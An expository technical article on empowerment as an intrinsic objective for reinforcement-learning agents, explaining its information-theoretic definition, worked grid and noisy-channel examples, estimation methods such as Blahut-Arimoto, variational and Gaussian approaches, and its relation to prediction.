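# Long-horizon empowerment as an intrinsic objective: influence over future states and accuracy of prediction

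## What does empowerment measure?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions could determine the state it ends up in. It is defined using information theory as the capacity, in bits, of a communication channel from the agent's possible actions to a later state of its world. An agent here is anything that acts and registers results, such as a bacterium, a robot or a simulated walker on a grid. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the measure as a general guide to behaviour for animals and machines with no particular goal at the moment. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it as an objective for artificial agents to maximise in place of a reward. Some would also require the agent to predict its world accurately, and some measure the agent's influence far into the future.

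### Actions as messages

*Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes the setting as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a sensor reading and picks an action. The action changes the state of the world, which then produces the next reading. An agent with memory can also use earlier readings to choose its action.

Information theory applies because one can treat an action as a message that the agent sends through the world. The later state is the message as received, which may be garbled. If an observer could work out from the later state which action the agent had picked, the action made a difference. Klyubin and colleagues give the two simplest cases. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control, while an agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has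 two futures to choose from.

Three standard quantities make this exact. The first is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32 bits (examples from Belikov, 2026, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty about the second variable minus whatever uncertainty remains once you know the first:

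$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

If a coin toss decides whether someone flips a light switch up or down, and the switch always controls the lamp, the switch and the lamp share 1 bit of information. If the bulb is dead, they share none.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Someone who leaves the working switch up on nine days out of ten sends only 0.47 bits a day through it, because the lamp is usually on and seeing it on conveys little information. The switch's capacity is still 1 bit, since a person who used both positions equally often would send that much. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity depends only on the channel, whereas mutual information also depends on how the sender uses it.

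### The n-step definition

Empowerment applies the last of these formulas to a sequence of actions. For an agent in state *s*,

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the next *n* actions, $S_n$ is the state after the last of them, and *n* is the measurement horizon. From a fixed starting state, each sequence of *n* actions has a probability of leading to each possible $S_n$. The value is the largest mutual information that any way of randomising over the sequences can produce.

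That last step makes the result independent of the agent's actual behaviour, because the formula ranges over all possible ways of acting. The result depends only on the state, the dynamics of the world and the set of actions available to the agent. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) makes the same point about the one-step case. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe this as removing the agent's controller and studying the body that is left.

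Removing the controller also lets empowerment measure causal influence rather than mere correlation. If a person opens an umbrella whenever it rains, open umbrellas correlate strongly with wet streets but have no influence over them. The definition of empowerment assumes that actions are chosen freely, without being prompted by anything in the world, so any information about the actions in a later state must be there because of the actions' effects.

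Empowerment also has to be conditioned on the state *s*. Suppose two rooms each have a switch, wired in opposite ways, so that "up" turns the lamp on in one room and off in the other. If an agent is equally likely to be in either room and doesn't know which, its action gives it no information about the lamp, so the capacity is zero. Once the room is known, the capacity is 1 bit in both. Salge and colleagues show that averaging over unknown starting states cannot raise the capacity. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* also notes that a single value for all states could not guide behaviour, because an agent choosing where to go has to distinguish one state from another.

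Definitions of empowerment differ in two ways. The 2005 version measures the agent's influence on its sensor reading after *n* steps, while later work often uses the state itself; the two agree if the sensor shows the whole state. The 2005 version is also open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes all *n* actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, later actions can respond to what happens along the way. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this generalisation to Philippe Capdepuy and treats it as the better starting point. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) observes that the closed-loop value can never be lower, because a responsive agent can still follow a fixed sequence. In a deterministic environment, the two versions give the same value for the final state, because an agent that knows where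 it starts can predict everything it would have responded to.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, the formula collapses into a count. Salge and colleagues give the argument, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, restate it as a short proof. Write the mutual information as $H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_n, s)$. The second term is zero, because the starting state and the actions together settle where the agent ends up. The first term is the entropy of the final state, and entropy is largest when all the possibilities are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely: pick one action sequence for each reachable state, ignore the duplicates, and choose among the picked sequences at random. So

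$$E_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

where $R_n(s)$ is the set of states the agent can be in after exactly *n* steps.

A walker on a square grid has five actions: move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Moving into a wall leaves the walker where it was. In the open, it can reach five cells in one step and thirteen in two. In a corner, walls block two of the four moves, so it can reach only three cells in one step and six in two.

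| Starting cell | Cells after 1 step | $E_1$ (bits) | Cells after 2 steps | $E_2$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Against one wall, away from corners | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

For open floor Klyubin and colleagues give the general rule, $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$.

Counting actions would overstate the walker's empowerment in the corner. It still has five actions there, but three of them (stay and the two blocked moves) leave it where it is. If it picked among the five uniformly at random, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information between its action and its next position would be only 1.37 bits. To reach the full 1.58 bits, it has to give each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

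The score can change a great deal depending on which outcomes the set-up counts as distinct. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on an otherwise empty grid and computed five-step empowerment around it. Without a box, the value is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, in every cell. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers the value slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box that the agent can push and see raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because ending in the same cell with the box in a different place now counts as a different outcome. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, the value returns to 5.93 bits in every cell, because the agent has the same physical power over the box but its position no longer distinguishes outcomes.

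When actions have uncertain effects, two actions may lead to overlapping sets of states, so the count no longer works and one has to compute the capacity itself. The count also depends on *n*, and a map of the same grid can look quite different at a longer horizon.

### Achieving the capacity and seeking it

The definition of empowerment contains a maximum over ways of acting, and an agent that "maximises empowerment" performs a second maximisation. The two produce different behaviour, though they are easy to confuse.

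Achieving the capacity at a given state means finding the distribution over action sequences that maximizes the mutual information. In the corner of the grid, this distribution sends the walker to each of three cells a third of the time, so an agent that acted on it would end up in one of the three at random. Salge and colleagues state that an empowerment-driven agent does not follow this distribution. It is used to calculate how the agent *could* affect the world.

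An agent that seeks capacity moves to states where capacity is high. A walker that looks one step ahead has 1.58 bits in the corner, so it moves to a cell along the wall, where it has 2.00 bits, and then to open floor, where it has 2.32. On a one-step measure, it then has no reason to prefer one open cell to another. The walker could take the same route every time. If it does, its actual actions share zero bits with its later states, because a choice that never varies carries no information. An agent can therefore be in the most empowered state available without using any of the influence that empowerment measures.

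Ji and colleagues distinguish *potential* empowerment, which is the capacity, from *effective* empowerment, which is the mutual information that actual behaviour produces. In their example, a hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there is in control, because every trail down is available, while a hiker who sets off down a trail is exerting control. Capdepuy drew the same distinction in 2011, but later work has often overlooked it. For example, *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes empowerment as a signal that rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for controlling their results. That is a fair account of effective empowerment, but an agent that seeks potential empowerment gets no reward for variety itself.

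The definition of empowerment does not include a rule for reaching high-empowerment states, so an agent needs a separate one. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) added the greedy rule that the walker above follows. The agent predicts the next state for each available action, computes the *n*-step empowerment there, and takes the action with the highest expected value. A more far-sighted agent treats the empowerment of each state as a reward and maximises the discounted sum along its path, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the planning discount γ. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate policies. One learns distinct skills, which are used to estimate how much the agent could do from a given state. The other travels to states where that estimate is high.

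Belikov adds a caution about the phrase "empowerment maximisation", because the capacity of a state is already a maximum and an agent cannot increase it by acting better in that state. The agent can train its behaviour to come closer to that capacity or to visit states with higher capacity. Changing the agent's body can also raise the capacity itself. In *Empowerment*, their other 2005 paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv did this by letting artificial evolution redesign an agent's sensors and actuators while its starting position stayed fixed.

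### A drive without a reward

An agent that maximises empowerment has an intrinsic objective, meaning one that comes from its relation to its environment and not from an external reward. A chess program trained on wins has an external reward, because someone decided that winning counts. The formula for empowerment includes no preferred outcome and would be the same for a chess program, a robot arm or a bacterium. Belikov applies a stricter test, under which a reward is intrinsic only if the agent can compute it from what it observes in its own lifetime. Much of the early work fails this test because the experimenter read the capacity off the simulation's source code, giving the agent a number it could not have found itself. To pass, the agent has to estimate its own influence from experience.

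Other intrinsic objectives, unlike empowerment, reward learning. Artificial curiosity, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, steers an agent away from anything fully predictable or too random to learn. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent whose empowerment is already high has no reason to explore its surroundings, even if it knows little about them. They regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

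### Where the idea came from

The two 2005 papers begin by objecting that designers of adaptive systems write a utility function for each task, which is useless for the next one. Living things seem to use something more general. One familiar candidate is homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, but these variables differ between species, which leaves open how to determine the variables for each one. In the second paper, Klyubin and colleagues add that evolution provides feedback mainly through death, in populations that are finite and often small. Feedback that sparse could hardly tune an animal's response to every situation it might meet.

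They hypothesized that there is a utility function that is both *local*, meaning an individual can evaluate it without knowing the whole world or its own distant past, and *universal*, meaning it takes the same form for every species. They found a candidate by asking what various specific goods have in common, which is that they give an individual more options. Sugar helps a bacterium survive longer and so reach more places, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. The board game Othello provided a precedent, since its strategy advanced when players noticed the value of *mobility*, the number of moves open to a player.

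Mobility counts moves, however, and different moves can have the same result. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but not if the feeling in the hands counts too. Klyubin and colleagues drew on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive the world in terms of what it lets them do, and treated results as different if the agent can perceive the difference. They therefore defined empowerment as the channel capacity from the agent's actuators to its sensors, and summarized the idea with the slogan "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

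Salge and colleagues later set out the behavioural empowerment hypothesis: evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. Nobody in this group defends the stronger claim that organisms actually compute a channel capacity. Klyubin and colleagues thought in 2008 that selection might favour highly empowered behaviour and then condense it into ordinary drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. The weaker "as if" claim is easier to believe but harder to test, because an animal that wants food, safety and mates will also tend to avoid corners and dead ends. Seeing it keep its options open therefore does not show that it is seeking options. Salge and colleagues say that the general hypothesis may be unsuitable for experiment and has to be applied to a particular scenario first.

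*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Brändle and colleagues in which people played Little Alchemy, a game about combining elements into new ones. Players appeared to prefer actions that opened up more possible actions later. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, although in such a game wanting more options is hard to separate from wanting to make progress.

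Lidayan and colleagues ran their own study in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. Adults and children played for up to twenty minutes with no stated objective and no visible score. Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements also had higher empowerment and visited a more diverse set of states, but a measure of information gain was not related to achievements. The way empowerment was calculated weakens this evidence. The researchers estimated one-step empowerment from the transitions each player had experienced, assigned a low value to anything untried, and added up the values over all states. Someone who tries more things in more places therefore gets a higher total whatever their motive, so part of the correlation is built into the measure. The total also doesn't show whether players headed for the states with the most options, as the behavioural hypothesis claims.

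## How is influence computed when the world is noisy or large?

On a slippery floor, two moves may land the walker in the same cell, so counting reachable cells no longer works. The capacity depends on how often each action leads to each outcome, and computing it means finding the action probabilities that maximize the information shared between actions and outcomes.

### A small noisy channel

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives outcome 0. Action 1 gives outcome 1 half the time and outcome 0 otherwise. Outcome 1 proves that the agent chose action 1, but outcome 0 could have come from either action.

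If the agent uses both actions equally, outcome 1 occurs a quarter of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.811 bits. The agent picks action 1 half the time, and its result is a coin toss, so 0.5 bits of that entropy is noise. The remaining 0.311 bits is the mutual information. The agent can increase it slightly by picking action 1 less often.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut found independently, reaches the best mixture by repeated correction. As Salge and colleagues set it out, it runs as follows:

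1. Start with a mixture that gives every action some probability. An action that starts at zero stays there, because the later steps only multiply.
2. For each action, compute how far its outcomes stand out from the average:

$$d_a = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$$

where $p(s')$ is the overall probability of outcome $s'$ under the current mixture.

3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d_a}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
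4. Repeat until the mutual information, which is the average of $d_a$ over the mixture, barely changes.

In the first round, $d_0 = \log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$ and $d_1 = \tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.75) + \tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 0.208$. The multipliers are 1.333 and 1.155, which turn the two probabilities of 0.5 into 0.667 and 0.577. Rescaling gives 0.536 and 0.464.

| Corrections made | Probability of action 1 | $d_0$ | $d_1$ | Mutual information (bits) |
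|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit the two $d$ values are equal, so moving probability from one action to the other no longer helps. The capacity is 0.322 bits.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows that using equal probabilities can underestimate capacity by much more than 0.011 bits. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same result and one has a different result, equal probabilities yield about 0.08 bits, although the agent can reliably choose between two outcomes and so has a capacity of 1 bit. The error can also grow with the number of steps. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has two actions with distinct results, but many longer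 sequences lead to a state that it can't leave. The capacity stays at 1 bit from one step to five, while the value for equal probabilities falls from 1 bit to 0.19, because most of the 32 five-step sequences end in that state.

### Why the cost explodes

To compute *n*-step empowerment, the algorithm treats every sequence of *n* actions as a separate action, so |A| actions give |A|ⁿ sequences. The grid walker has five actions, which give 3,125 sequences of length five, about 9.8 million of length ten and about 95 trillion of length twenty.

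Most of this work is redundant. On open floor, the 9.8 million ten-step sequences lead to only 221 cells. In a deterministic world, a program can avoid it by growing the set of reachable cells one step at a time and discarding duplicates. This shortcut doesn't work with noise, because two sequences may have results that overlap but aren't identical.

Jung and colleagues say the computation for each correction grows with the square of the number of sequences, times the number of random samples they draw per sequence. For a pendulum with five motor settings, three steps and 200 samples, that is about 3 million terms per correction. They allowed up to 150 corrections for each state. Going from three steps to six would multiply the computation by more than 15,000.

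A large number of states can also make empowerment hard to compute. An agent that sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible observations, far too many to list. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged the algorithm unsuitable for a robot that has to compute its empowerment while moving.

One way to reduce the computation is to consider fewer action sequences. Jung and colleagues held each motor setting for several simulation steps, so three choices covered more time. Salge and colleagues describe another method, "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the short sequences that contribute most, extends each from its endpoint, and repeats. A little noise helps this method favour sequences that end far apart, because their outcomes overlap less than those of sequences that end in neighbouring cells. Without noise, both pairs would count equally. If the remaining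 calculation is exact, leaving out sequences can lower the result but cannot raise it, because restricting a channel's inputs never increases its capacity.

### Predicting the action from its outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided listing the sequences by turning the calculation round. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the outcome reveals about the action:

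$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

Here $A$ is a whole sequence of actions and $S'$ the final state. The first term depends only on the agent's own mixture. The second requires the true probability of each sequence given where the agent ended up, which the agent doesn't know. Mohamed and Rezende train a neural network, *q*, to predict the sequence from the starting and final states, and use its predictions instead:

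$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A \mid S', s)\big]$$

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. An imperfect predictor *q* assigns the actual sequence a lower log-probability, on average, than a perfect one would, so the estimate falls below the true value. The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and *q*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when *q* is exactly right.

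In the two-action channel, when the agent takes action 1 with the optimal probability of 0.4, the correct probability of action 0 given outcome 0 is 0.75. A predictor that uses this value recovers the full 0.322 bits of influence. An overconfident predictor that uses 0.9 recovers only 0.215 bits, which underestimates the agent's influence by a third even though the world is the same.

With this method, the agent can average over its own experience and does not need to know the transition probabilities. Training alternates between improving the predictor and shifting the mixture towards action sequences that the predictor can identify from their results. If both steps were exact, this would be the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm again. Because the networks handle a sequence one action at a time, the amount of computation grows linearly with the horizon rather than exponentially.

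Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates against exact values in simple room layouts with at most 400 states and a horizon of five. The network received only images as input. The highest-scoring locations matched. In a two-room layout, the correlation with the exact values was 1.00 and the R², which measures how much of their variation the estimates account for, was 0.90. The estimates rose and fell almost exactly with the exact values, but their scale or level was probably off. They are good enough for an agent choosing where to stand, which needs only the ranking, but they are weaker support for reporting the results in bits.

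The rooms were also an easy case. A predictor learns most about the places its agent visits often, so an unfamiliar state may look less empowered than it is. The final number is also not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Mohamed and Rezende limit the entropy of the mixture because the maximisation can otherwise diverge in some continuous models, and they take the result from another network, fitted by regression, which can overestimate or underestimate it.

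### Skills in place of action sequences

*Variational Intrinsic Control*, by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2017), replaces the sequence of actions with a skill. At the start, the agent draws a label *z*, which selects a way of behaving until the skill ends. The objective is the mutual information between the label and the final state, $I(Z; S_{\text{final}} \mid s)$. A network again predicts the cause from the result, and the agent's reward for one run is

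$$\log_2 q(z \mid s, s_{\text{final}}) - \log_2 p(z \mid s)$$

With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 3 bits if the final state identifies the skill's label and zero if it provides no information about the label. The agent therefore learns skills that end in recognisably different places. The number of labels need not grow with the number of steps, so a skill can last a long time without a rapid increase in the number of possibilities.

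However, *K* skills can convey at most $\log_2 K$ bits. With ten skills, the estimate cannot exceed 3.32 bits, even on open floor, where the walker's true five-step value is 5.93 bits and reaching it would require 61 skills. The estimate also depends on which skills the agent has learned so far, so a rise during training may mean that the agent has moved to a better state or only that it has become better at using the same one. Later work, including Latent-Predictive Empowerment, combines skills with a learned model of their results.

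*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) mapped the values that two skill-learning methods assigned to different states. For a ball in a box, both methods gave the expected map, with high values in the middle and low ones near the walls. Neither reproduced the reference map for a pendulum. The methods' designers wanted diverse behaviour rather than accurate maps of empowerment, so the pendulum result is a stronger objection to using the scores as measurements of empowerment than to the methods themselves.

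### Continuous states need a stated resolution

The position of a robot arm is a real number. If an agent could set and read that number exactly, it could store a message of any length in the decimal places. Between 0 and 1, three decimal places distinguish 1,000 positions, or 9.97 bits, and six distinguish a million, or 19.93 bits. Each additional decimal place adds more bits, so without noise the capacity is infinite.

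A computer simulation has finite precision, but it is usually so fine that almost every action sequence ends in a different state. Empowerment in nearly every state then equals the logarithm of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues call this result meaningless because it doesn't distinguish between states.

The researcher therefore has to decide how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. One way is to divide the range of outcomes into bins, but the edges of the bins can create differences that do not exist in the world. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to different numbers. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent looks more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.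 Very narrow bins also inflate the estimate, because each contains few samples and chance patterns look like influence.

The other way is to add noise. For a single Gaussian channel, in which the noise follows a bell curve, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

where *P* is the limit on the average squared size of the action's effect and *N* is the variance of the noise. With *P* = 1 and *N* = 0.01, the capacity is 3.33 bits. Cutting the noise variance to 0.0001 doubles it to 6.64. The power limit is just as necessary, because an agent that could act with unlimited force could drown out any amount of noise.

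Jung and colleagues added Gaussian noise to otherwise deterministic simulations. Too little noise gave nearly maximal empowerment everywhere, and too much blurred the effects of all actions together. They found suitable levels by trial and error and said they had no full account of how noise, horizon and step size interact. When they learned the dynamics from experience, they predicted several steps ahead by passing only the average prediction from each step to the next. This understates the uncertainty and makes outcomes look easier to tell apart, so the empowerment estimate tends to be too high. They considered the error negligible at their horizons of three and five steps, but it would matter more over longer ones.

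### Treating the world as a Gaussian channel

Gaussian noise also makes a much faster calculation possible. Suppose that, close to a given state, the final state depends linearly on the actions:

$$S' = G(s)\,A + \text{noise}$$

The matrix $G(s)$ records how strongly each action pushes each part of the state. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits it into separate directions, each with its own strength $\sigma_i$. With noise of variance 1 in every direction, the capacity is

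$$E(s) = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\right)$$

The last step is to divide the available power *P* among the directions. The best method, called water-filling, gives power to the strongest direction until the next unit would add as much capacity in the second strongest, then to both, and so on. If two directions have strengths 2 and 1 and the total power is 0.5, the first gets all of it. If the total is 1, the first gets 0.875 and the second 0.125, for a capacity of 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 for an equal split.

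Salge et al. and Zhao et al. both omit the square on $\sigma_i$ in this formula, although the decomposition they use requires it. If their code also omits it, that would change how power is divided and could change which states score highest.

Salge and colleagues needed to know the dynamics in advance, but Zhao and colleagues learn the matrix from experience. Neural networks translate observations and action sequences into new coordinates, and another network produces a matrix for each state. The networks are trained so that the original data can be recovered from the new coordinates and the linear formula, applied in those coordinates, predicts the final state well. The method doesn't train an action predictor, and it doesn't need to learn a mixture of actions because water-filling computes the best one.

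In their tests, the Gaussian method and two variational ones all learned to keep a ball near the centre of a box, but only the Gaussian method consistently balanced a pendulum upright. Its estimates also varied less across ten training runs. It kept a simulated one-legged hopper standing with a horizon of 64 steps, which is far too long to list every action sequence.

Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, in contrast to the variational bounds, but this holds only if the learned linear channel is correct. Their reference map for the pendulum came from a linearised three-step calculation with Gaussian noise, so it shared the assumptions of the method that matched it best. The balancing result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that map. The values in bits are harder to interpret because the noise has a variance of 1 in the learned coordinates. If the network stretches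 those coordinates, empowerment rises without any change in the agent's control. Zhao and colleagues found that different methods gave outputs on different scales, and they compared normalised maps and relative variation instead of bits.

Linearity also limits the Gaussian method. Near a box the agent can push, one more step may suddenly make many new outcomes possible, and Salge and colleagues warn that the method smooths such jumps away. It suits systems that change smoothly, such as a balancing pole, better than those that change abruptly, such as a room with a locked door.

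### When the agent can react

All the sequence-based methods above assume that the agent commits to its actions in advance, so they can miss much of the control it has. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a revolving door sends an agent at random into one of two rooms with oppositely wired switches, and that the agent can see which room it is in. The agent then presses "up" or "down", and the researcher looks only at whether the lamp is on.

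If the agent has to choose its press before going through the door, the lamp comes on half the time whatever it chooses, so the open-loop value is 0 bits. If it can react to the room it enters, it can follow the rule "up in the first room, down in the second" to turn the lamp on, or the reverse to turn it off. The closed-loop value is therefore 1 bit, where the message is the choice of rule rather than the press.

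The gap depends on what the researcher measures. If the measurement includes both the room and the lamp, the press can be worked out in either case, so the open-loop value also becomes 1 bit. Reacting may still help a little. Suppose action 1 is unreliable in the first room, as in the noisy channel above, and action 0 is unreliable in the second. An agent that commits in advance does best by using both actions equally and gets 0.311 bits. An agent that can see the room uses whichever action is unreliable only 40 per cent of the time and gets 0.322 bits.

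*To Feed or Not to Feed Back* (2010) recounts Claude Shannon's proof that feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a channel without memory, in which each use is independent of the last. Feedback can raise capacity when earlier events affect later transmissions, as they do in the revolving-door example. An agent's world usually has memory, because actions change the state in which later actions take place. Salge and colleagues nonetheless expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. Philippe Capdepuy had already worked out an example in which feedback increased empowerment.

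Feedback also requires a different measure of influence. Once actions respond to states, ordinary mutual information counts traffic in both directions, so it would credit the umbrella-carrier of the earlier example with influence over the rain. Capdepuy used *directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990. Writing $S_i$ for the state that follows action $A_i$,

$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, S_i \mid S_{1:i-1})$$

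Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next state beyond what the earlier states give. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* restates a conservation law that the total mutual information between actions and states equals the flow from actions to states plus the flow from states back to actions. In the umbrella case, all of the mutual information flows from the weather to the person, so the directed information from actions to weather is zero.

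There are even more ways to react than fixed sequences, so listing them all is impractical. In *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes* (2017), Tiomkin and Tishby derived a recursion that computes the directed information one step at a time, much as a planner computes the value of a route from the values of its parts.

### Why published figures differ

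*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents three successive definitions of "empowerment", and the estimation methods add further variants.

| Version | What the agent chooses | Where its influence counts | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | Fixed action sequence | Sensor reading after the last action | Maximum mutual information |
| Capdepuy | Actions that may react | Whole series of observations | Maximum directed information |
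| *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* | Actions in any chosen time window, which may react | Observations in any chosen time window | Maximum generalised directed information over a stated class of agents |
| *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* | Actions that may react | Whole series of states | Maximum directed information, with any other agent's behaviour held fixed |
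| Mohamed and Rezende | Fixed action sequence | Final state, as a network encodes it | Estimate based on a lower bound |
| Gregor and colleagues | Skill that may react | State where the skill ends | Lower bound on what the learned skills convey |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed action sequence | Final observation in learned coordinates | Capacity of a fitted Gaussian channel |

The differences are large even in a simple world. On open floor, the grid walker can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits. It can take 25 distinguishable paths to those cells, so a measure that covers the whole trajectory gives 4.64 bits. In the corner, the two values are 2.58 and 3.46 bits. A paper that used the second measure could therefore report more bits even if its agent had no more control over where it ends up.

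Whether the target is observations or states matters for the same reason. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use the agent's observations by default and ask researchers to flag results that rely on the full state, which is usually available only in a simulator. One weakness of using observations is that a sensor that merely echoes the agent's actions raises the score.

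A figure may also measure effective empowerment rather than the maximum. The effective value cannot exceed the maximum, because the maximum is taken over a set of behaviours that includes the actual one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* proves this for directed information. A learned estimate often lies between the two.

Takahashi and Hayashi want to compare machines by their empowerment per joule, which makes sense only if the bits are comparable. They ask researchers to report the resolution or noise model, the horizon and the estimator details, and to hold the resolution fixed across the systems they compare. The unit also needs checking, because Jung and colleagues report some values in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

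## Does influence already include accurate prediction?

An agent has high empowerment only where its actions have predictable results, but researchers have disagreed about whether seeking empowerment would lead it to learn to predict its world. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) recount both positions in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2010 that empowerment gives an agent no motive to build an accurate model, and that existing work had assumed such a model. Salge and colleagues later speculated that an agent has to model its world accurately to control it, so seeking empowerment might also improve its model. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "predictable", which can refer to the world itself or to how well the agent understands it.

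### Variety minus noise

Applied to an action and its outcome, the entropy formula for mutual information becomes:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

The first term is large when many different outcomes are possible from the current state, and the second is small when the action determines which of them occurs. Influence is the first term minus the second, so it is high when both conditions hold.

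An experiment by Yiu and colleagues separates the two terms. They showed 80 children and 120 adults three on-screen machines that each produced a star when another star was placed in one of their slots. One machine always produced the same size of star, another produced a size that matched the slot, and the last produced a random size. If the three slots are used equally often and the three random sizes are equally likely, the machines score as follows.

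| Machine | Variety (bits) | Noise (bits) | Influence over size (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size from every slot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Random size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

The first machine is perfectly predictable, yet its user has no influence over the size. Predictability alone earns nothing.

When Yiu and colleagues added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, 81 per cent of adults and 46 per cent of children chose the new slot on the machine whose star sizes matched its slots, compared with one in three expected by chance. But anyone who needs a particular star has a practical reason to choose that machine, whether or not they value influence. A better test was which machine people would keep to play with. Among adults, 59 per cent kept that machine. Only 31 per cent of children did, and their choices were spread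 about evenly over the three.

### Influence as a gain in prediction

The same formula also describes a contest between two forecasters. Both know the current state, but only one knows which action the agent has taken. Each assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes and pays a log loss, the average of $-\log_2 q$, where *q* is the probability it gave to what actually happened. For the forecaster that knows the action, this loss has two parts:

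$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(S' \mid A,s)\big] = \underbrace{H(S' \mid A,s)}_{\text{irreducible noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid A,s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid A,s)\big)}_{\text{model error}}$$

Model error can't be negative, and it is zero when *q* matches the true probabilities. The lowest possible loss is therefore $H(S' \mid A,s)$. By the same argument, the other forecaster's lowest possible loss is $H(S' \mid s)$. The difference between the two is the mutual information, so an agent's influence equals how much knowing its action improves the best possible forecast.

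A theorem supports using log loss in this role. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, considered all measures that value extra information by how much it lowers the best achievable loss. They required that this value never increase when the thing being predicted is simplified without losing anything relevant to the extra information. With three or more possible outcomes, only mutual information, which is the reduction in log loss, meets this requirement, up to a choice of units. With two outcomes, other measures also meet it. The result still holds when forecasters share background knowledge, such as the current state.

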